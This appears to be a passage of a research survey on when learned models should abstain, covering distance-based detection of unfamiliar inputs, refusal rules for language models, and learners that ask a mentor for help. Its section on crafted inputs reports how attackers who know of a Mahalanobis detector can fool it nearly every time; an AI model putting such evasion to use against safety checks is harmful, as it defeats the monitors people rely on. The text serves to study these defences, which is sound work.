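Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed masking the parts of a map where conditions differ too much from those at the sampled sites. They first standardize each input variable and multiply it by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant variables barely affect the distance. The *dissimilarity index* of a location is then

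DI = (distance to the nearest training sample) / (average distance between training samples).

These distances are between environmental conditions, not locations, so a site in the Alps can be close to a sampled lowland site on the map and still have a high index.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the samples into groups and predicts each group from the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every sample relative to the samples outside its group. After removing outliers, they take the largest value as the threshold, and call the accepted part of the map the *area of applicability*. The threshold is meant to accept only locations about as unfamiliar as those in the cross-validation, so that the error measured there should still apply, whereas a conformal threshold limits false refusals. *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, 2026), a guide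 to the software, still uses this definition.

Measuring errors across a whole map requires knowing the true value at every location, so Meyer and Pebesma simulated those values. They used real European climate data to create 972 artificial mapping tasks, each with 25 to 100 sampled locations. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error, while the error outside was much larger.

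Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues tested the method again on similar simulated data in *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (2025). Meyer is also an author, so this is not an independent check. The table shows the paper's two tests and one of the 2021 simulations. All errors are root-mean-square errors for a quantity that Meyer and Pebesma scaled from 0 to 1.

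| Samples | Share of map accepted | Cross-validation error | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random (2021) | about 97% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 100, random (2025) | 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 | about 0.29 |
| 100, in ten clusters (2025) | about 96% | 0.11 | 0.08 | about 0.4 |

The approximate errors and the 97% follow from the other published figures. In the 2021 example, the masked area covered about 3% of the map, including parts of the Alps and the Norwegian coast, but accounted for about half of the total squared error.

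In this example, the dissimilarity index matched the pattern of errors, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation fell to 0.62 when the variables were not weighted by importance. The variation between the trees of the random forest, a common measure of uncertainty in such maps, did not match the pattern of errors.

### One model with two areas of applicability

The accepted area depends on how the modeller runs the cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 samples in 50 tight clusters. When samples are assigned to cross-validation groups at random, most have a close neighbour from their own cluster in another group. The cross-validation error is 0.019, the threshold is strict, and the mask covers most of the map. When each cluster is kept in one group, the model has to predict whole clusters it has not seen. The error rises to 0.036, and the accepted area becomes much larger.

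The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, each roughly equal to the cross-validation error for that area. A map user may reasonably want either the small area with a low error or the large area with a higher one. But researchers do not agree on how to split the samples for cross-validation. Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report that there is still no consensus on how to evaluate a map when, as is usual, there is no independent random sample of the area.

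### Sparse places inside the accepted area

Because the dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest sample, Schumacher and colleagues also counted the training samples within the threshold distance of each location. Inside the area of applicability, errors were above the cross-validation error at locations with few such samples and well below it at locations with many.

The count was also the better predictor of error. For the random samples, a curve fitted to the count explained 74% of the variation in the true error, compared with 57% for the dissimilarity index. For the clustered samples, the figures were 71% and 40%. But the count greatly overestimated the error in some places.

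Schumacher and colleagues then mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 real sampling sites. The western Amazon had few similar samples but low dissimilarity, so a mask based on the nearest sample would accept predictions there. The true species counts across the continent are unknown, so they could not test whether those predictions were wrong.

The simulations favour methods based on distance because the simulated quantity depends entirely on the climate variables, so most errors come from gaps in the samples. Real ecological data often lack important variables, and Schumacher and colleagues expect this to weaken the link between the count and the error.

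### Robots that hand over control

A robot that refuses to predict must still do something. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) had the robot ask a human teacher to demonstrate the right action. The robot learns a classifier that assigns an action to each situation. It asks for a demonstration if the situation is novel, meaning too far from all earlier demonstrations, or ambiguous, meaning the classifier's confidence is too low. The teacher can also correct an action that the robot took without asking.

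Each demonstration becomes a training example, so the robot can act alone the next time it meets a similar situation. In a simulated driving task, a robot that chose when to ask for demonstrations needed fewer of them than one whose teacher decided when to give them. The full method, which also used corrections, gave the best overall results. But one robot with one attentive teacher is an easier case than Waymo's fleet during San Francisco's power failure, when the cars' requests created a backlog.

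### Withholding the output of a language model

Developers can train a language model to refuse requests in the text it generates, often depending on what the user asks for. A distance rule instead compares the model's internal representation of the input with those of its training examples, and withholds the output if the distance is too large.

Refusing requests far from the training data can give different results from refusing harmful requests. A request for help with a crime may closely resemble examples on which the developers trained the model to decline, so a distance rule would accept it. The same rule could reject a harmless cooking recipe given to a model that summarizes news, because the recipe is far from that model's training data.

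*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 study by Ren and colleagues in which a model trained to summarize BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". To detect unfamiliar articles, Ren and colleagues used the model's *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent a *token* (a word or part of a word). They averaged the embeddings of all tokens in a text and computed the Mahalanobis distance of this average from those of the training texts.

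Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide what is unusual about the text. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has two with embeddings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the texts cannot be distinguished by any distance between their averages.

AP-OOD instead learns how to weight the tokens. For a learned direction w, the weight of a token with embedding z is proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how much more weight goes to tokens that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's first token gets 98% of the weight. The weighted average is then (0.96, 0.96), and its dot product with w is 1.93. In the unfamiliar text, both tokens get equal weight, and the dot product is 0. AP-OOD combines the differences from the training data along many such directions. With β = 0, all tokens count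 equally, and the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested refusal by distance on a model that summarizes BBC articles. They set each rule's threshold to accept 95% of familiar articles and measured the share of unfamiliar texts that the rule also accepted. *Perplexity*, the usual alternative to a distance, measures how improbable the model's output is under its own probabilities.

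| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance of averages | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 77.8% | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 79.4% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 48.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 47.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The older distance accepted almost as many CNN and Daily Mail articles as a rule that refused 5% of texts at random, which would accept 95% of them. It worked well only on texts of a different kind, such as dialogues. AP-OOD also worked on the unfamiliar news articles. It would refuse 87 out of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 50 out of 1,000 familiar ones.

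Translation from English to French was much harder. AP-OOD accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts on average and 94.2% in one collection of news, while perplexity accepted 77.1% on average. Perplexity came closer to AP-OOD here than in summarization because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has acceptable summaries. When an article has many equally good summaries, the model gives each one a low probability, even if the article is familiar.

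These results show how well the rules recognize unfamiliar texts, but Hofmann and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries and translations that remained after refusal were better. A model may translate an unfamiliar collection of news well, in which case refusing would be a mistake. The researchers also note that such methods are hard to apply to large general-purpose models, because companies often keep the training data secret, and because the data are so broad and the training has so many stages that it is unclear what should count as unfamiliar.

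### Errors and distance in vulnerability detection

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, measured errors directly. They collected 8,065 pairs of C or C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and tested whether models could classify a function as vulnerable or not. The two versions often differ by only a few tokens, so a model cannot succeed just by recognizing a project's style.

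The test set had 845 pairs. About half resembled the training data. The others came from projects absent from training, involved new kinds of repair, or concerned vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured the cosine distance to the nearest training example, using features from an early layer of CodeBERT, a small model of program code. They first rescaled the features to have equal spread in every direction. The best version of this score separated unfamiliar from familiar code with an average AUROC of 0.739. A simplified Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.547, probably because code forms many separate clusters.

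They then sorted the test functions by distance and compared this order with the errors of a CodeBERT classifier. The classifier was correct on 83.4% of the nearest tenth but only 47.9% of the farthest tenth, slightly worse than guessing. The share of repaired functions that it wrongly flagged as vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

Refusing distant code helps less than this contrast suggests, because most functions lie between the extremes.

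| Functions, by distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest 30% | 71.6% |
| Middle 30% | about 62% |
| Farthest 40% | 53.4% |
| All | 61.4% |

The figure for the middle group can be calculated from the other three. A system that refused the farthest 40% would be right on about 67% of the rest. To reach 71.6%, it would have to refuse 70% of all functions, and would still wrongly flag about a third of the repaired ones. Distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.593.

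Even these gains may be overestimates. Ievtushenko and colleagues used the test set to draw the boundaries between the groups, and chose the layer and number of neighbours by how well they separated the familiar and unfamiliar test groups. A deployed system would have to fix these choices in advance.

The kind of unfamiliarity also mattered. Code with recently disclosed vulnerabilities was the farthest from the training data on average, but the classifier was more accurate on it (57.4%) than on code from new projects (51.7%). Some errors had little to do with distance. For "use after free" bugs, where a program uses memory it has already released, accuracy was 54.2%, although the training data contained many examples and the test functions were only moderately distant.

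Distances computed with CodeBERT were also somewhat predictive of accuracy for a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which has over 50 times as many parameters. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% on the nearest code to 53.9% on the farthest, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so a system relying on that confidence would have missed most of the decline. However, distance was even worse at separating this model's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.556.

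For repaired functions, comparing the distances to each class was more useful. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured whether a repaired function was closer to vulnerable training examples or to repaired ones. This separated false alarms from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.636. The false alarm rate was 58.8% in the tenth of repaired functions that were closest to vulnerable examples relative to repaired ones, and 9.4% in the tenth that were relatively furthest from them.

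## When distance to the data misleads

A distance rule can refuse an input that the learner would have handled well, or accept one on which the learner is wrong, as with the "use after free" bugs, which lay only moderately far from the training code. Both errors become more likely as the number of input variables grows, because the data cover less of the input space and distance becomes a less reliable guide to which inputs belong together.

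### Distances in many dimensions

Suppose every input variable lies between 0 and 1, and the learner needs at least one example in every cell of side 0.1. With 2 variables there are 100 cells, and with 10 variables there are 10 billion. With 10 variables, a million examples would leave at least 99.99% of the cells empty.

Distances also become nearly equal as the number of variables, m, grows. For two random points in the cube, the squared difference in one variable has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Means and variances both add over independent variables, so the squared distance has a mean of m/6 and a standard deviation of √(7m/180), which grows more slowly than the mean.

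| Input variables | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.62 | 37% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 1.97 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 166.7 | 6.24 | 4% |

When training and new points are drawn uniformly from a unit cube with 1,000 dimensions, no length scale ℓ works well. If ℓ = 1, the RBF kernel between two typical points is about 10⁻³⁶, so every new point from the cube looks unfamiliar. If ℓ = 12.9, the typical distance between points, the kernel is between 0.58 and 0.63 for about 95% of pairs, so all new points from the cube look about equally familiar.

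A single unusual value can also go unnoticed. Suppose one of the 1,000 variables has a value of 3 but never exceeds 1 in the training data. This raises the average squared distance to the training points by 6.2, which is only about one standard deviation. A rule that checked each variable separately would catch it.

High dimensionality may be one reason the RBF kernel did not excel at detecting unfamiliar images in the digit experiments described earlier. Each image has 784 pixels, and D'Angelo and Henning suggest that 1,000 training examples were too few to cover such a large space with a short length scale. A kernel built on a better measure of similarity than pixel distance might help.

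### Functions that vary often

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, studied learners that predict with a constant plus a weighted sum of kernels centred on training examples. Support vector machines and Gaussian processes both have this form. It was already known that such learners can need far more data as variables are added. For a wide class of kernel averages, if n₁ examples give a certain error with one variable, the same error with m variables takes on the order of

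n₁^((4 + m)/5)

examples. If 100 examples are enough with one variable, the formula gives 10,000 for 6 variables and a million for 11.

Their own argument is about how often the function varies, which can be a problem even with one variable. A constant plus k RBF kernels of equal width can cross zero at most 2k times on a line. The same limit applies along any straight line in a space with more variables, because the learner's output along that line is also a constant plus at most k kernels. If the correct class switches 1,000 times along some line, as it would across stripes, the learner needs at least 500 kernels, and therefore at least 500 examples.

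*Parity* is a more extreme case, in which the label of a string of m bits depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any one bit changes the label, so the m nearest neighbours of every input have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues prove that a learner with equally wide RBF kernels centred on such strings needs at least 2ᵐ⁻¹ kernels to get every label right. For 20 bits that is 524,288 kernels, half the number of possible inputs.

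The rules for abstaining also fail on parity. Suppose the training set contains every 20-bit string except one. The missing string has 20 neighbours at distance 1, the smallest distance possible, so a distance rule accepts it. Those neighbours all have the same label, so Hellman's voting rule accepts it too. The predicted label is wrong because changing one bit changes the parity.

Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that parity is artificial by arguing that it can be extended to a smooth function of continuous inputs that varies just as often. The bound depends on where the kernels are centred. If the centres need not be possible inputs, m + 1 kernels are enough. A few lines of code compute parity, so a learner that preferred functions with short programs could learn it from few examples. The difficulty shown by the theorem comes from assuming only that nearby inputs have similar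 answers.

Real data rarely fill the space they are in. Photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but only the angle changes from one to the next, so they lie along a curve. Bengio and colleagues accept that only the dimension of such a curve or surface matters for nearest-neighbour methods. These methods use distances between close neighbours, which are almost the same as distances measured along the surface. If ten photographs are enough to cover the curve, they are enough however many pixels each one has.

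This helps only if the surface has few dimensions and the correct answer changes slowly along it. The number of separate regions with a constant label can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the surface. If the surface is strongly curved, a method that estimates its shape from neighbouring examples must cover it with many small, nearly flat patches. Each patch needs at least one more example than the surface has dimensions.

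A learner also can't refuse every input that lies off the surface. D'Angelo and Henning point out that slight noise is likely to move an image off it without making the image meaningfully unfamiliar. The learner therefore has to accept inputs within some distance of the surface, and a novel input may lie within that distance.

### Refusal where generalization would have worked

A learner that has found the rule for parity can answer correctly on strings far from all its examples, so refusing them would waste correct answers. D'Angelo and Henning argue that learning well and being uncertain away from the data can conflict. They drew 35 noisy examples from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5, or about two periods. They fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and another with a periodic kernel, which treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as identical.

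| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on withheld examples | 0.029 (± 0.016) | 0.014 (± 0.008) |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |
| Uncertainty away from the data | high | low |

The periodic kernel had half the error, although the errors varied a lot. Its higher log marginal likelihood means that the observed labels were about 60 times as probable under it. Someone who chose the kernel by marginal likelihood would therefore choose the periodic one, which gives no warning outside the data.

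D'Angelo and Henning explain the conflict with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, an upper limit on the error on new examples. The limit rises with the training error and with how far the learner has to move from its prior beliefs to fit the data. Prior knowledge that rules out most wrong functions keeps this movement small. But it also rules out many of the functions that fit the training data and disagree elsewhere, which leaves the learner less uncertain away from the data.

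If the wave continues, the periodic kernel's confident predictions at x = 100 are good, and the RBF kernel abstains there unnecessarily. If the wave stops at x = 13, the periodic kernel's confident predictions beyond that point are wrong. The 35 examples are the same in both cases, so choosing between the kernels requires other knowledge about the wave.

An engineer could use both kernels, predicting with the periodic kernel and abstaining when the RBF kernel's variance is high. This keeps the lower error near the data and still makes the learner abstain far from it. But the learner also abstains at x = 100, so it loses the extrapolation that made the periodic kernel attractive.

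In the experiments on digit images, the least accurate of the eight kernels, at 98.76%, had the highest AUROC for images of clothing, 0.996. The most accurate, at 99.48%, had an AUROC of 0.988. These differences are small, but this time the more accurate kernel was an RBF kernel, so a designer cannot assume that an RBF kernel is the cautious choice.

Training a network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give equal probability to every class on unrelated images. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had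 changed.

For many uses, Li and colleagues prefer a model that keeps working on inputs far from its training data to one that flags them. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, wants the model to diagnose from the new images rather than refuse every one. Designers also build image networks to ignore harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position, so the networks' outputs are a poor way to detect these changes.

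Measuring distance in the features of a trained network does not reduce its accuracy, because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. An engineer can then compare accuracy on inputs near the training data and far from it before deciding whether to refuse any. This comparison does not help with inputs from a scanner on which nobody has tested the network.

### Novelty close to the data

A learner that abstains only far from its training data can still make large errors near that data if the right answer changes over a short distance. In the two-point example with ℓ = 1, the Gaussian process has a variance of 0.005 at x = 1.1. If the true function drops to −5 just beyond x = 1, the prediction there is badly wrong, but the variance is too low to make the learner abstain.

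In a deep network, the learned features determine which inputs are close. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped almost completely in feature space, a problem called feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, so no threshold on that distance could reliably tell them apart.

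They argue more broadly that such methods measure the wrong thing. A large feature distance means an input has unusual features for this network, and low confidence means the network cannot decide between the known classes. Neither is the same as coming from a different source than the training data. Confidence did no better in their tests. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

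Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to see how much of the error any feature distance could avoid. A real detector never has labelled unfamiliar images to train on. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult collection of other objects. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more.

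A second part of the error arose because irrelevant features obscured the ones useful for detection. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An engineer therefore cannot tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

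The colour of an artefact, a foreign mark in an image, can affect how well a method detects it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compared 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Varying the artefact's colour reduced detection more for feature-based methods than for confidence-based ones. The study traced this to directions in feature space that vary a lot with colour, and removing those directions reduced the problem for several of the feature-based methods.

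### Why an accurate density is not enough

A perfect model of the training data is not always the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example with a single variable, where familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that scores each input by its density under the true familiar distribution gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes the density fall steadily from left to right over all the inputs. The model now describes the familiar data very badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.921.

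The reason is that the best score is the ratio of two densities,

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and the training data only give information about the denominator. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, moving the model to the left would be a disaster. A score based on distance from the familiar data is a reasonable compromise when novelty might come from any direction, but a detector that knows the direction can do better.

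The same thing happened with real ImageNet features from a standard network. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. The new matrices described the features less accurately, but detection improved at every step.

They also argue against relying on epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, no uncertainty about a network's weights remains, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input, including unfamiliar ones. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened as the training set grew, approaching the ordinary network's performance.

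This argument does not cover every model. D'Angelo and Henning note that uncertainty may remain outside the data region even in the limit of infinite data. For example, if a Gaussian process has the kernel exp(−distance/ℓ) and the function is known exactly at every point from 0 to 1, 86% of the prior variance still remains one length scale outside that interval. With an RBF kernel, whose functions are much smoother, no variance would remain there in principle. A designer who wants uncertainty to remain however much data there is therefore needs a rougher kernel than the RBF.

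### Replies and newer benchmarks

One possible remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else, but this works only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

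Training on larger and more varied collections helps more, but progress on difficult cases was slow. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image still had an error above 5%, and real detectors did clearly worse.

A detector can also score poorly because the test is flawed. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. Memos served as the unfamiliar class, but they had been part of the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC was 0.911. The table shows the effect on two standard distances, and includes three other document classes that Balachandran removed in the same way. The last column is for a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar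 examples. It uses the changes in the model's features when parts of the model are switched off.

| Unfamiliar class | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Classifier trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, left in the training data | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos, removed | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Résumés, removed | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.992 |
| Forms, removed | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.967 |
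| Scientific documents, removed | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |

This does not refute Li and colleagues. The mistake was in how one test was built, and when Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs of it, the check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons. Across 19 corrected tests, the classifier trained on both kinds of data still outperformed detectors trained only on familiar data. In the hardest case, posts about Apple hardware among other newsgroup posts, its AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.51 to 0.60 for the detectors.

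Evidence also supports distances as a sensible choice among imperfect methods. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 image models and found that the best detector depended heavily on how the model had been trained. For models with unusual training, it recommends methods based on distances or other feature statistics, including nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance, because their performance is typically more stable.

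Even the best available detector may miss most novel inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's validation set, so they are very close to the familiar data. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance were the best of 21 detectors for six of eight models, usually by a small margin. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of an ordinary classifier and a detector accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

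The same benchmark also tested eight models that compare images with text. For six of them, detection improved by 1.4 to 8.7 points when the detector had a list of words for things outside the known classes. The choice of words mattered a great deal. This fits the argument about density ratios, since the list gives the detector some information about what novel inputs might look like.

### Inputs crafted to look familiar

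An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Such inputs lie close to real data by design, so the proofs that confidence falls as inputs get far from the data give no protection against them.

RBF networks looked promising early on. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed adversarial examples on models that are too linear, and compared several models on altered images of handwritten digits.

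| Model | Error rate on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with a softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (piecewise linear, like a ReLU network) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%, so a threshold could have rejected most of its mistakes. (As in DUQ, the outputs for the ten classes need not sum to 1.) It was still wrong on more than half of the altered digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that RBF units generalize poorly. The test also covers only attacks that aim to cause errors, while an attacker who knows about the threshold would also try to keep the confidence high.

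Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, tried to keep this caution while improving accuracy. They put an RBF layer on top of a small deep network and rejected any input whose features were too far from every class. Without rejection, their best version classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary network. They then set the rejection threshold so that accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, counting refusals as errors, and attacked the networks with 100 test images.

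For each image, an attacker can aim for any of nine wrong classes. The table shows the average number of these that three attacks achieved.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rejection | 99% | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Deep RBF network | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Deep RBF network | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| Deep RBF network trained with noise | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
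| Deep RBF network trained with noise | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A stricter threshold made every deep RBF network harder to fool, but also made it refuse more inputs. The RBF layer did not protect the network enough on its own. Without noise in training, the RBF network did much worse than the ordinary one against attack B. Training with noise did not help the ordinary network.

A fourth attack usually succeeded against all the networks. When both networks had been trained with noise, the attack had to change the images about 1.5 times as much to fool the deep RBF network as to fool an ordinary one. Some of the altered images had begun to look like the wrong digit, so a person might have misread them too. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested only handwritten digits and a two-layer feature extractor, and said that harder datasets and more powerful networks still needed testing.

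Later tests on photographs were less encouraging. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that work with already trained classifiers. They altered the images to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Even so, none of the detectors was adequate, and only the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version detected some of the altered images.

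An attacker can also disguise an unfamiliar input as a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2024 survey, reports that the Mahalanobis distance detects ordinary unfamiliar inputs well but fails drastically when an attacker alters them. It describes the relative Mahalanobis distance as more robust.

How well such a detector works depends on what the attacker knows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested heavily altered photographs, which a distance-based detector should catch easily. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker took it into account, and at least 99% of those attacks still succeeded. The attacker did not need the detector's exact settings, because a detector fitted to different data failed in the same way. A nearest-neighbour detector based on angles missed even the photographs from the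 attacker who ignored it.

A version of the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class failed against the informed attacker, like the others, when its threshold was set on held-out data. It had seemed to resist the attacker when the threshold was set on the same data used to fit the detector, but it was then refusing 77% of ordinary photographs.

The Lipschitz error bar from the section on nearby examples holds even for crafted inputs, whatever the attacker knows, as long as L is large enough. But it requires measuring distance between the inputs themselves, and with thousands of pixels, few new images are close enough to a training example for the learner to answer. Measuring distance between features lets the learner answer far more often, but the guarantee no longer holds, because a small change to the image can move its features a long way, including into a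 region that the detector accepts.

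## Asking for help when an input is unfamiliar

Refusing to answer does not by itself enlarge the region in which a learner can answer. If the learner receives the right answer after each refusal, as the robot did when it asked its teacher for demonstrations, it may eventually be able to work almost alone. How many refusals this takes depends on what the learner can assume about the right answers and on how serious an error would be.

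### Learning without guessing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined a strict version of this problem, *KWIK learning*, named after their paper *Knows What It Knows*. The learner starts with a class of functions that contains the true one. In each round, an adversary chooses an input, and the learner either predicts the function's value or outputs "I don't know" and is then shown the value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the true value. The learner's performance is measured by how many times it outputs "I don't know". *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention.

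A learner of this kind needs few refusals to learn a linear function without noise. Suppose the true function is a weighted sum of three numbers with unknown weights, and the learner has observed the value 3 at (1, 1, 1) and the value 1 at (1, 0, 0). The value at (0, 1, 1) must then be 2, because this input is the difference of the other two. The input (0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of earlier inputs, so the learner refuses to predict its value. Each refusal adds a linearly independent input to the examples, and with d variables there can be only d of these, so the learner refuses at most d times. It can also answer at (1000, 0, 0), far from both examples, because its decision to answer doesn't depend on distance.

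If the class of possible functions is finite, the learner can keep a list of those that fit the observations and answer only when they all agree. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from who is present whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each time the learner refuses to answer, the outcome it then observes rules out at least one pair, so it refuses at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could be in the bar.

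The same method can also need a very large number of examples. Suppose a lock has n switches and opens at exactly one setting, and the learner has to predict whether a given setting opens it. A learner that predicted "shut" every time would be wrong only once. Under this method, though, the learner must refuse to predict because any untried setting might be the right one, and each time the lock stays shut it rules out only that setting. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) puts the worst case at 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is 1,048,575 for 20 switches.

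The lock is an extreme case of a *conjunction*, a rule that holds when several conditions are all true. For conjunctions of n variables in general, Li, Littman and Walsh report that a guessing learner needs at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of refusals that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). Later researchers relaxed KWIK's ban on errors to permit a fixed number of them. In the lock example, permitting one error removes the need for any refusals, but this doesn't help if that error is irreparable.

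Noise raises the number of refusals because the learner has to average several observations. Estimating a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 refusals under the bound in the 2008 paper. For noisy linear functions, the bound rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴. The method for that case decides whether to answer partly by how many earlier inputs lie near the new one.

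KWIK learning came out of research on exploration. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks for the cheapest route through a network of roads. When it does not know the cost of a road, it provisionally assumes the cost is zero, which encourages it to try the road. This is sensible if a bad road only wastes time, but if a bad road could destroy the agent, it should stay off roads with unknown costs until somebody else has shown it what to do.

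### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that can ask a mentor for help. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. In each round t, the learner observes an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor demonstrates an action, which is used as the learner's action for that round.

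The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Even with a payoff of 0.999 in every round, that product is 0.37 over 1,000 rounds and 0.00005 over 10,000. The total loss has to shrink to zero here, whereas most theory of online learning, where a learner has to perform well while it learns, only requires the average loss per round to do so.

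*Regret* is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's on the same inputs:

R_T = [μ₁(x₁, m(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, m(x_T))] − [μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)],

where m(x) is the mentor's action at x. In the 2025 conference version, Plaut and colleagues take the logarithm of each product before subtracting. This matters if the mentor is unreliable. A mentor with a 1% chance of survival and a learner with a 0.1% chance differ by only 0.009, although the learner is ten times less likely to survive. Their logarithms differ by 2.3.

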